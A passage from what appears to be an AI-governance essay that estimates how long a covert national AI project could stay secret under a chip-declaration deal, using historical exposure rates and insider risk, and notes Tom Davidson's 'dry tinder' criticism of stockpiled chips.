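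Those declared chips would also let the other side respond. If the US discovered a Chinese project in 2036, it could use tens of millions of H100e to catch up. The researcher Tom Davidson criticises Plan A for this stock of chips, which he calls "dry tinder", because both countries could use it in an unrestricted race if the deal broke down.

The sponsor must keep a slower project secret for longer. At the 14 per cent yearly risk of exposure estimated from the five weapons programmes, a project would have about a 22 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years. The commenter who favours a shutdown puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent. If that refers to a decade, the yearly risk is at least 11 per cent, close to the historical rate, though this is only one person's guess. A large project would probably be harder to keep secret. At the 41 per cent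 yearly insider risk in the earlier example of a project with a million H100e, the chance of lasting ten years is about one in 200.
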